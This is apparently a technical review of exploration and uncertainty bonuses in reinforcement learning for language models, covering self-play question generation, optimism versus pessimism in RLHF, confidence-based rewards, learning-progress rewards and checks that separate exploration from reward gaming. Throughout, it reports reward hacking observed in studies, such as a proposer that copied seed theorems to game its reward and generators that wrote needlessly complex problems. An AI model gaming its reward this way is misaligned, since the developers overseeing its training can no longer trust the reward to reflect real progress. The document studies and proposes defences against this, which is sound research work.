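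Questions with checkable answers can still be useless for training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies self-play to theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper argues that even in this setting, the generator learns over long runs to hack its reward by writing artificially complex problems that don't help the solver improve. Checking the answers would not catch this behavior, which is an observed counterpart to the theoretical worry about tunnel vision.

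The remedy gives the same language model a third role as a guide, which scores each problem on how relevant it is to unsolved target problems and on how clean and natural it is. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. Relevance to a chosen target gives some indication that the answer is worth knowing, which solver uncertainty does not. But the guide's score is also a proxy, and a generator trained for long enough might learn to write problems that only look natural and relevant.

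### Questions from documents

Few questions outside mathematics and programming have answers that a program can compute, but a document can supply an answer. In *SPICE* (2025), the generator reads a text and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the text. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed collection of documents with pages from the open web, which it finds by dividing a subject into ever narrower topics.

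Both methods still reward the generator most when the solver succeeds about half the time. In *WIST*, if p̂ is now the share of answers that match the reference, the reward for a valid question is

exp(−(p̂(1 − p̂) − 0.25)² / σ)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls for easier or harder questions. Invalid questions incur a penalty, and the system skips a document if the solver gets every valid question about it either always right or always wrong. The next table gives average scores across mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, as *WIST* reports them.

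| Base model | No self-play | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Both document-based methods beat R-Zero on every model, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Better-posed questions may explain the gains, but the documents also bring in knowledge that the models may have lacked, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

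A reference answer prevents the solver's majority vote from defining the truth, but it doesn't make a question sensible. If a document mentions that Ben is older than Anna, "18" is a correct reference answer to the sweets question, but a solver that can't see the document has to guess. It will be right about half the time, so the generator gets close to the maximum reward. *WIST* checks validity with a set of rules for malformed or unverifiable questions, and this question could easily pass.

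*Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, has a more direct check. The solver first tries each new question with the documents that the generator found while writing it. If it still can't reach the reference answer, the question is probably faulty, although a faulty question can pass if the solver guesses correctly. For the sweets question, this check would show whether the documents contained the missing fact. Later attempts, in which the solver has to search for itself, would test whether it can find that fact.

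## Whether to reward or penalise uncertainty

*CDE* gave an answer a bonus when the critic heads disagreed about its reward, to encourage the policy to explore where the reward was uncertain. Researchers who worry about reward hacking measure much the same disagreement, between several reward models, but subtract it from the reward because they suspect that an answer with an uncertain score may have a high score by mistake.

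Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both positions from one formula. They replace an answer's single reward with a range of possible rewards r, and score the answer as

score = ±k log E[e^(±r/k)]

where k is the weight of the KL penalty and E averages over the possible rewards. If these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

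score = μ ± σ²/(2k)

With the plus sign (optimism), uncertainty raises the score. With the minus sign (pessimism), it lowers the score by the same amount.

### Optimism when new labels follow

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. In the online version, people keep comparing new answers during training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual case for optimism in this setting. If an optimistic reward estimate is right, the policy has found a good answer, and if it is wrong, the next comparison helps correct it.

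Without a bonus for uncertainty, the policy tries an answer only by chance. Xie and colleagues prove that this can be slow even with two possible answers. If the reference model almost never gives the better one, there is a fixed chance that training without a bonus stays well short of the best policy for ½e^(1/(8k)) rounds, where k is the weight on the KL penalty. That is about 260 rounds for k = 0.02 and 134,000 for k = 0.01. The number grows because a weaker KL penalty makes it worthwhile to move to much rarer answers, which the policy must first sample.

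Their method, XPO, adds one term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each round compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. The added term is

bonus = −α Σ log π(y)

where α is a weight and the sum covers all the reference model's answers so far. The bonus therefore grows as those answers become less probable.

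It isn't obvious why this counts as optimism. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, present a similar method, VPO, with a derivation that makes the connection clear. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty satisfies

r(y) = k log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + V

where π_ref is the reference model and V is the best value the objective can reach for that prompt. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so one can set the average reward of the reference model's answers to zero. Averaging the equation over those answers then gives

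V = −k E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

Making the reference model's answers less probable raises V. So when several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours those under which a better policy is possible.

After T labelled comparisons, the gap between XPO's best policy and the best possible one is guaranteed to shrink roughly as √(C/T), so halving the gap takes about four times as many labels. C measures how widely the available policies differ in the answers they favour, and in the two-answer example it is at most 2. The proof assumes that the best policy is among those available and that an answer's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference in reward. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*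 (2025) aims to remove this kind of exponential dependence on R.

Labels do not make noise harmless, because C can be enormous. Suppose the available policies include a million that each always write a different random string. C is then at least a million, and the number of labels the guarantee requires grows in proportion to C. People can reject the strings one at a time, but the policy may still produce another that nobody has judged.

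The practical bonus also follows less closely from the theory than it seems to. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that simply rewarding a high V under a KL penalty produces the same policies as using no bonus. Under several related penalties, the bonus even favours answers that the reference model already gives often. The formula that XPO uses in practice does meet their condition for optimism, which is that rarer answers get a stronger push. But rarity is a proxy for uncertainty about the reward, so gibberish, which is also rare, can get a stronger push too.

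In their experiments, the bonuses had small effects when a reward model supplied the labels. With a Mistral model, answers beat those of the base model 78.4% of the time without a bonus, 79.7% with XPO, 78.6% with VPO and 81.0% with the best of their own bonuses. With a Llama model, XPO and VPO did slightly worse than no bonus. The gain was larger on 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts, where a program checked the answers. Average pass@16 on three benchmarks rose from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%.

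### Pessimism about a fixed reward model

When the comparisons are fixed, no new labels will arrive to correct an overestimate, so Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the same term. They show that this produces a cautious policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Their guarantee for this case requires the data to cover good answers, since being cautious doesn't show how good an answer is if nobody has compared it.

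Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models still generalise poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, which is a good reason for caution. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean offers little protection because one model's large error can still raise it.

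Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of their pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean when k is very large and the lowest score when k is very small. The variance rule is exact for normally distributed rewards but can be very inaccurate for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, so the mean is 0.6. With k = 0.1, the variance rule gives −2.96, far below the lowest score, while the full formula gives −0.84.

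*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models on a summarisation task. Training on the ensemble's mean reward still led to reward hacking, and subtracting the disagreement stopped it. The paper suggests that the penalty may also keep the policy away from good but unusual answers.

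### Choosing the most familiar answer

Yu and colleagues need only one reward model. They turn random network distillation, a novelty bonus, into a penalty for choosing the best of N answers, and call it caution. First, they sample ordinary answers to the GSM8K training questions from the small Llama model. A second network then learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on those answers. Its error on a new answer shows how unfamiliar the answer is, and they choose the answer with the highest

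reward − λ × prediction error

No correct solutions are needed to train the second network. The table gives percent accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

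The penalty greatly reduced the damage from a large N on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, and helped somewhat on MATH-500. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, although the second network had trained only on GSM8K. The choice of features mattered, since accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9% when the target was a random network, as in the original bonus. A larger second network also did slightly worse, apparently because it also learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers.

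Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000 candidates. The answer ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty could also demote an unusual correct answer. Yu and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that caution beats plain selection when N is large, but they assume that the true reward depends only on familiar features. This assumption excludes answers that are good because of something new about them.

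### Two answers with the same average reward

Whether to add or subtract uncertainty depends on whether someone will check the uncertain answer and correct its estimated reward before further training reinforces it or a user relies on it. Suppose answer A is certainly worth 1, while answer B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, so both have a mean of 1. With k = 0.5, the formula of Hahami and colleagues scores B at 1.66 under optimism and 0.34 under pessimism, so the sign alone determines which answer scores higher. The next table gives the total reward over 100 uses.

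| Choice | If B is worth 0 | If B is worth 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B every time, with no label | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| B once, then the better answer after a label | 99 | 200 | 149.5 |

Trying B risks losing 1 for a chance to gain 100 if there is a label, but without one it adds risk and gains nothing on average. In practice, choosing B without a label is likely to be worse, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. An optimistic rule would also still choose B if its mean were only 0.5, losing an average of 0.5 on every use.

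The label also has to reduce the uncertainty. If B's value were drawn independently for each use, a label on the first use wouldn't help predict the value on the second. A label from someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one wouldn't reduce the uncertainty either.

When a label arrives matters as much as the label. A developer who plans to collect new comparisons next month but first trains for thousands of steps on a fixed reward model has reason to be pessimistic during those steps. The same developer could be optimistic when choosing which answers to send to annotators and pessimistic when choosing which to give to users.

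Unlike an entropy bonus, which never fades, an inflated estimate should fall once labels contradict it.

### Rewards for certainty

If rewarding uncertainty encourages noise, an alternative is to reward certainty. Some developers do this to train models without correct answers, on the theory that a model is more often right when it is confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards, mainly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

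| Reward | What earns it | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |

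The fourth reward reverses the sign of the perplexity bonus and is just as easy to game. If a 200-token answer averages 0.5 nats of surprise per token, adding 800 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to about 0.11. The last reward favours short answers because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003.

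The model trained with majority voting at first matched or beat one trained on the correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while its test scores fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

They explain both phases by what they call sharpening. Let p be the probability that an answer agrees with the majority. The ideal update under a KL penalty is

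new p = p e^(1/k) / (p e^(1/k) + 1 − p)

With k = 1, five such updates would take p from 40% to 99%. Real updates make only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer stays the same. Because the formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, sharpening helps when it is right but reinforces the error when it is wrong.

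In a separate experiment, the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the most likely answer more likely.

How long a model trained before collapsing depended largely on how well its confidence matched the truth at the start. In majority-vote training, He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of a model's rewards agreed with the correct ones. The weakest of seven models reached that point at step 34 and the strongest, Qwen3-8B-Base, at step 383. When they trained the same two models with ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 0.4 points for the weakest and 17.1 for the strongest. A quick collapse is therefore a useful sign that a model will gain little from RLVR.

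Small training sets are an exception. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour mostly on those problems. In one run, nearly all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, yet scores on two other mathematics tests improved. The gains can't have come from learning those answers, so they probably reflect a general shift towards answers the model already favoured.

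He et al. also tried rewarding a model based on its own checks of its solutions to a number puzzle, in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. At around step 200, the model began to exploit the checks, and they became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, the share of correct solutions kept rising, and the model did much better than one rewarded for low entropy. The checks were imperfect, but they depended on the arithmetic as well as on the model's confidence.

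R-Zero did both, rewarding the generator for questions on which the solver's answers disagreed and the solver for agreeing with its own majority answer. Both models eventually got worse. Neither rewarding nor penalising uncertainty is safe by itself, because a model can become more or less certain without becoming more accurate.

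## Rewards for learning instead of uncertainty

Another approach is to reward the agent when a model's predictions improve, instead of rewarding or penalising uncertainty. Pure noise never becomes more predictable, so on average the agent earns nothing for producing it, no matter the amount.

### Compression progress

The general form of this idea comes from Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. When it finds one, it earns the number of bits saved:

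reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

where C is the length of the description. Prediction and compression go together, because a model that confidently predicts an observation can encode it in very few bits.

Suppose a screen has shown 1,000 squares in a row, each black or white. An agent that doesn't know the pattern needs one bit to store each square. If the colours alternate and the agent notices, it can replace the list with a rule of perhaps 20 bits and earn a reward of 980 for the bits saved. It then has no more bits to save, so the reward stops. If the colours are random, no rule will be much shorter than the list, and the agent earns nothing.

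Schmidhuber stresses that the old and new models must be tested on the same history. Otherwise, an agent could walk from a screen of static into a dark corner, where its errors would drop although it had learned nothing. The description of the history also has to include the model, because a large neural network can memorise 1,000 random colours and then "predict" them perfectly, even though storing them in the network takes as much space as listing them. A designer who measures only prediction errors on old data would miss this memorisation, and has to test the model on fresh data instead.

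The full scheme is hard to run because retesting a model on its entire history takes a lot of computation, and the reward may arrive long after the actions that earned it. The reward also shrinks as the agent learns, and Schmidhuber notes that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee optimal behaviour when rewards change in this way.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, avoids the retesting by using two networks. The first, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. After each step, the agent calculates ε, the logarithm of the prediction's mean squared error, and stores it in a short queue. The second network, the error model g, learns from the queue to predict the error for a given observation and action.

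Both networks update at regular intervals. The queue then contains errors that the dynamics model made before its update, so the error model learns how well the previous version did. The reward compares that with the current version:

reward = g(o, a) − ε

If the squared error in a corridor falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the agent earns a reward of log 2 = 0.69. In front of a noisy television, the dynamics model soon learns to predict roughly the average picture and stops improving. Pictures close to the average then earn small positive rewards and unusual ones earn small negative rewards, which cancel out over time.

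The formula resembles noise subtraction with the sign reversed, so an LPM agent earns a bonus when its error is smaller than expected rather than larger. An unfamiliar room could therefore reduce the agent's reward at first, if the error model predicts that errors there will be as low as elsewhere. The agent earns a bonus only once its predictions of the room start to improve.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the errors,

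reward ≥ information gain / c

for some positive constant c, and that the reward is zero if the model has learned nothing. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality is weaker than that. It guarantees a large reward when the agent learns a lot, whereas a designer worried about gaming needs the opposite guarantee, that a large reward means the agent has learned a lot. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent might have started with, while the algorithm has only one previous model and averages over its recent errors. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

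In the simplest experiment, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 was followed by a random image of another digit. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. With noise subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two cases until then.

Hou and colleagues then measured how much of a three-room maze each agent explored without a task reward. The LPM agent visited 1,434 of the 2,176 possible states when the middle room had a wall of random pixels, and 1,340 when random photographs appeared whenever it chose to stand still. In both cases it explored more than any other agent. Without noise, it explored slightly less than an agent using a method that rewards states far in time from earlier ones.

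The drawback of this robustness is clearer in a driving task, where a small car has to build up speed to leave a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and fills its observations with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of positions and speeds that each agent covered.

| Method | Without noise | With noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
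| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, since its coverage varied by about 15 points between runs.

On three Atari games, each with and without added noise, LPM scored highest in four of the six settings. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. LPM's exploration reward had faded by then but jumped when the agent entered a new part of the game, so any initial penalty for unfamiliar rooms was evidently brief.

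### Paying a teacher for its student's progress

R-Zero rewards a question generator for questions that the solver answers inconsistently, whether or not the solver learns anything from them. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, instead reward the generator for what the solver learns. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a small Llama model, a teacher and a student, and a set of mathematics problems, each of which the model failed in all 128 attempts. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that, with most existing methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails.

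Each round of SOAR has four steps:

1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 questions, with an answer to each.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten steps.
3. The trained copies and the original student attempt the same 64 hard problems.
4. Every question in a set earns the teacher the average gain in accuracy of the copies that trained on it.

If the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, one of the trained copies becomes the new student, and the teacher has to improve on it. Otherwise, all the copies are discarded. The teacher never sees the hard problems, and nothing checks whether its own answers are right.

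Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions by training new students on them together with the hard problems. The table gives pass@32, in percent, on hard problems that neither teacher nor student had trained on. HARP is another collection of competition problems.

| Extra training questions | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| From a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 | 9.6 |
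| From SOAR | 18.9 | 12.3 |
| 128 real questions from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 |

SOAR's questions provided most of the benefit of real questions. They also helped on OlympiadBench, a third collection, where pass@32 rose from 6.9% to between 10.6% and 12.0%. The comparison with the difficulty reward is less certain, because results on MATH varied by 5 to 8 points between runs.

A stronger model judged 65% of SOAR's questions well-posed but only 33% of its answers correct, compared with 55% correct answers from the teacher rewarded for difficulty. However, that teacher's questions were much less varied. By one measure, 128 of them contained about 11 distinct kinds of question, compared with 28 for SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that variety and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck. So many faulty questions may also have survived because all 64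 questions in a set share one reward, so a faulty question receives the same reward as the useful ones in its set.

The reward is also very noisy. One extra correct answer out of 64 raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so the threshold of 0.01 is less than one extra problem per student. Averaging over four students reduces the noise, but picking the best of four sets still favours sets that scored well by chance. SOAR limits this by promoting the student with the median score in the best set rather than the highest. During one run, the teacher's reward oscillated for long periods between promotions. Sundaram and colleagues interpret these periods as the teacher searching for useful questions, but noise alone could produce the same pattern.

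Each round requires 16 student training runs. A complete SOAR run for a model with only three billion parameters used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours.

### Gradients in place of training runs

*CompassPlay* (September 2026) replaces the student's training runs with an estimate from calculus. Let θ be the solver's parameters and L(θ) its loss on the correct solutions to a set of reference problems, which is lower when the solver gives those solutions a higher probability. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a newly proposed task. One small training step on that task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

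For a small step, the change in a function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the movement. If g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss, then

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η g · g_ref

so training on the task should lower the reference loss by about η g · g_ref. The dot product is positive if the task and the reference problems pull the parameters in similar directions, and negative if they pull in opposite directions.

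CompassPlay then divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = g · g_ref / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. The first task has the larger dot product, but most of its effect is in a direction that doesn't help with the reference problems. The cosine measures improvement per unit of movement, so a proposer can't raise it just by writing tasks with large gradients. A task with a random answer should earn little, because there is no reason to expect its gradient to point in the reference direction.

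In a comparison with one run each, the dot product led the cosine on mathematics for much of training but fell behind later. Over the last quarter it averaged 45.2%, against 48.1% for the cosine. This could have happened because the proposer learned to produce large gradients, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The main coding experiment used the *Absolute Zero* setup with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, although all the proposed tasks were about code. The next table gives average accuracy (%) over the last quarter of training.

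| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward for the proposer | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 | 50.4 |

CompassPlay scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than the difficulty reward. Part of the mathematics gain may come from the reference set, since the difficulty reward had no information about mathematics. CompassPlay needs about a third more computing time per step, and when both had used 69 GPU-hours, its lead was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

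CompassPlay uses much less compute than SOAR. A CompassPlay run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, while a reimplementation of SOAR on the same system took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, more than eleven times as much per step. The accuracy comparison is less informative because the SOAR result comes from a single short run that departed from the original method in five ways. That run ended at 33% on mathematics, below the 41% of the untrained model.

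### Copied theorems

In CompassPlay's second experiment, on theorem proving in Lean, the proposer gamed the reward. It wrote each new theorem after seeing a seed theorem that the solver had already proved. The setup had no separate reference solutions, so the reference gradient came from the solver's proof of that seed.

The proposer can most easily match the gradient of a proof by asking for the same proof again. Renaming a theorem's variables from a and b to x and y hardly changes the proof, so the cosine stays close to its maximum. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were close copies of their seeds, judged by the tokens they shared. With a difficulty reward, the copy rate had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. In an audit at iteration 39 of the CompassPlay run, 77.5% of the theorems were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

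The reward measured progress accurately, but it counted progress on theorems the solver could already prove, when the designers wanted progress on unsolved ones. Training on a copy of the seed probably does make the solver better at proving the seed, which it could already prove.

Sundaram and colleagues had run into a similar problem. In early experiments, SOAR's teacher often copied the example questions it was given, so they removed the examples. In CompassPlay's coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

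For theorem proving, the remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct tokens that the theorem and its seed share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. An exact copy has a J of 1 and earns no reward. With this factor, the copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to iteration 150.

The novelty factor is a proxy too, because it counts changed names as novelty. If a theorem has 20 different tokens and the proposer renames five of them, the two versions share 15 of their 25 combined tokens, and the copy keeps 40% of its reward. But at iteration 40, only 1.0% of the theorems were pure renamings, so the proposer had not exploited this by then.

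With the novelty factor, CompassPlay needed 93 iterations to prove as many target theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150 the difference was small, with 2,031 theorems proved versus 2,010, and each method had only one run. Up to iteration 115, the version with both factors was ahead of the difficulty reward by 13.6 theorems on average, and the version that copied its seeds was ahead by 3.1. The solver attempted every unsolved target theorem in each iteration, which may explain why so much copying did so little harm.

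### Forgetting and relearning

An agent can learn the same thing twice if it forgets it in between. Suppose a model's loss on a test falls from 2.0 to 1.5, rises to 1.9 as the model forgets, and falls to 1.5 again. If the agent gains reward equal to each fall and loses reward equal to each rise, its total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.5, which matches the overall improvement. If the designer sets negative rewards to zero, the total is 0.9, and the agent can gain another 0.4 each time the model forgets and relearns.

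Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove in general that if the reward is the signed fall in loss on a fixed test set that the agent can't influence, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward equals the improvement from start to finish. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, but here the final value still counts, so an agent that ends with a better model receives more reward.

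Many systems don't meet these conditions. *CURIOUS* (2018), which trains a simulated robot arm on several skills, gives more practice to skills whose success rate is changing, whether up or down. When the robot forgot a skill it had mastered, its measured learning progress on that skill increased, so it practised the skill again. This is useful if forgetting is an accident, but the same rule would reward an agent for letting its skills lapse.

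*Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that prediction-error bonuses, including random network distillation, depend on the model remembering the states it has visited. If the model forgets a room, the room looks new again and the agent can earn the bonus there again. LPM could also be vulnerable to forgetting, because it measures progress only where the agent currently is. If the model forgets one room while the agent explores another, the agent loses no reward at the time, and it may earn a reward for relearning the first room when it returns.

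### Worthless lessons and slow ones

Compression progress also rewards learnable but worthless information, which an agent could manufacture in any amount. In a well-known counterexample, a machine encrypts a million ones with a secret 128-bit key, shows the agent the result and then reveals the key. At first the text looks random and takes a million bits to store. With the key, the agent can compress it to a few hundred bits. The machine can then repeat this with a new key. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) raises the same kind of objection and credits it to Rayhawk.

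The secret key would earn nothing under SOAR or CompassPlay, because learning it doesn't help with the reference problems. A fixed reference set excludes most worthless lessons, but it requires the designer to know in advance what is worth learning. It can also exclude valuable lessons, such as one in geometry when none of the reference problems involves geometry.

Slow progress is harder to reward. SOAR's students train for only ten steps before their test, so a subject that takes a hundred steps to improve their scores looks useless. Suppose one kind of exercise adds half a point of accuracy in each of its first ten sessions and then nothing, while another adds nothing for 50 sessions and then 30 points. A reward for immediate progress favours the first exercise for those ten sessions and gives the agent no reason to start the second afterwards.

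CompassPlay partly addresses this. SOAR's accuracy doesn't change until the solver produces a correct answer, but CompassPlay's reference loss can fall long before that, as soon as the correct solution becomes slightly more probable. However, calculating the loss requires a correct solution, and nobody has one for the most valuable unsolved problems.

An agent could instead try to predict which subjects it will eventually make progress on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study when such predictions are possible, under several assumptions about which patterns are likely to occur in the data. With such a prediction, an agent could persist through a long stretch without visible progress, but it would be working for a predicted reward until the progress came, and the prediction could be wrong.

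## Tests that tell exploration from reward gaming

The proposer that copied theorems earned a high reward for learning, and only a comparison with the seed theorems exposed the copying. Any exploration bonus needs a similar outside check, because the bonus can rise in the same way whether the policy is exploring or gaming. Six checks can help tell the two apart. Researchers have used some on language models and some only on game-playing agents, and a few are still proposals.

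### Training on the rewarded outputs

If an output carries information, a model that trains on it should become less uncertain about similar outputs. Researchers can test this by collecting a few hundred questions that earned large bonuses, getting their answers from a trusted source and splitting them at random into two halves. They train a copy of the model on one half and measure its uncertainty about the other half before and after. They train a second copy on the same number of questions that earned small bonuses. If the first copy's uncertainty falls no more than the second's, the bonus probably isn't rewarding information.

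Entropy is a poor measure of improvement here because training can make a model confident without making it right. Suppose a model gives a right answer and a wrong answer 50% probability each. Training that raises either answer to 90% lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. Log loss, the negative log of the correct answer's probability, falls from 0.69 to 0.11 if the right answer rises to 90%, but increases to 2.30 if the wrong one does.

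The trusted source matters because a solver that trains on its own majority votes can become certain of its answer to the question about Anna and Ben's sweets without learning anything.

The check can also mislead if versions of the same question end up in both halves, because memorisation then looks like learning. It can miss a hard but valuable subject, which may show no improvement after a short training run.

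Nobody seems to have tested this proposed check as an audit of a language model's exploration bonus. The closest published studies used improvement as a reward. Hou and colleagues rewarded game-playing agents for improvements in prediction, and SOAR rewarded a teacher for its students' gains on hard problems.

### Disagreement between models

A second check uses the entropy decomposition. Several models with different training data or starting points each answer the same question several times. The entropy of the pooled answers, minus the average entropy of each model's own answers, measures how much the models disagree. If the bonus mostly follows the randomness within each model, it rewards noise.

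Small samples can badly distort this calculation. Suppose three identical models each write ten random strings, all different. Each model appears to have an entropy of log 10 = 2.30 nats, and the pool appears to have log 30 = 3.40. The apparent disagreement is 1.10 nats, the most that three models can show. One can correct for this by shuffling the thirty strings among the models and recalculating. The result is still 1.10 nats, so none of the apparent disagreement is real.

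Even real disagreement between models may reflect only different habits, as with the sweets question, and low disagreement may mean only that the models make the same mistake.

Dai and colleagues nearly used this check when they found that their critic heads disagreed less about familiar questions than about new ones. In Hou and colleagues' driving game, however, noise that the agent could trigger cut the ensemble's coverage by a third. Disagreement is therefore better evidence after the models have trained on a source than before.

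### Rerunning and rewording

Another sign of noise is a result that changes when nothing relevant has changed. To check for this, an evaluator can ask the same question with a different random seed, then reword it or rename the people in it. If a test program decides the reward, the evaluator can run it several times on the same code, then again after adding a blank line. The repeated runs expose a program that draws random numbers, and the blank line can expose one that bases its result on the text of the code.

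A test on answers in ordinary language must not count a change of wording as a change of answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by measuring variation in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, used a language model to group answers that implied each other, and calculated the entropy over the groups. If a model names the capital of France with "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times, the entropy over wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is zero. If such answers earn a large bonus, the bonus is rewarding differences in wording.

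Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at detecting wrong answers, and ordinary entropy scored 0.691. The score is the chance that a wrong answer looks more uncertain than a right one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, semantic entropy can treat a consistent model as uncertain if it groups answers too finely, as it did when it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different launch dates for a television service.

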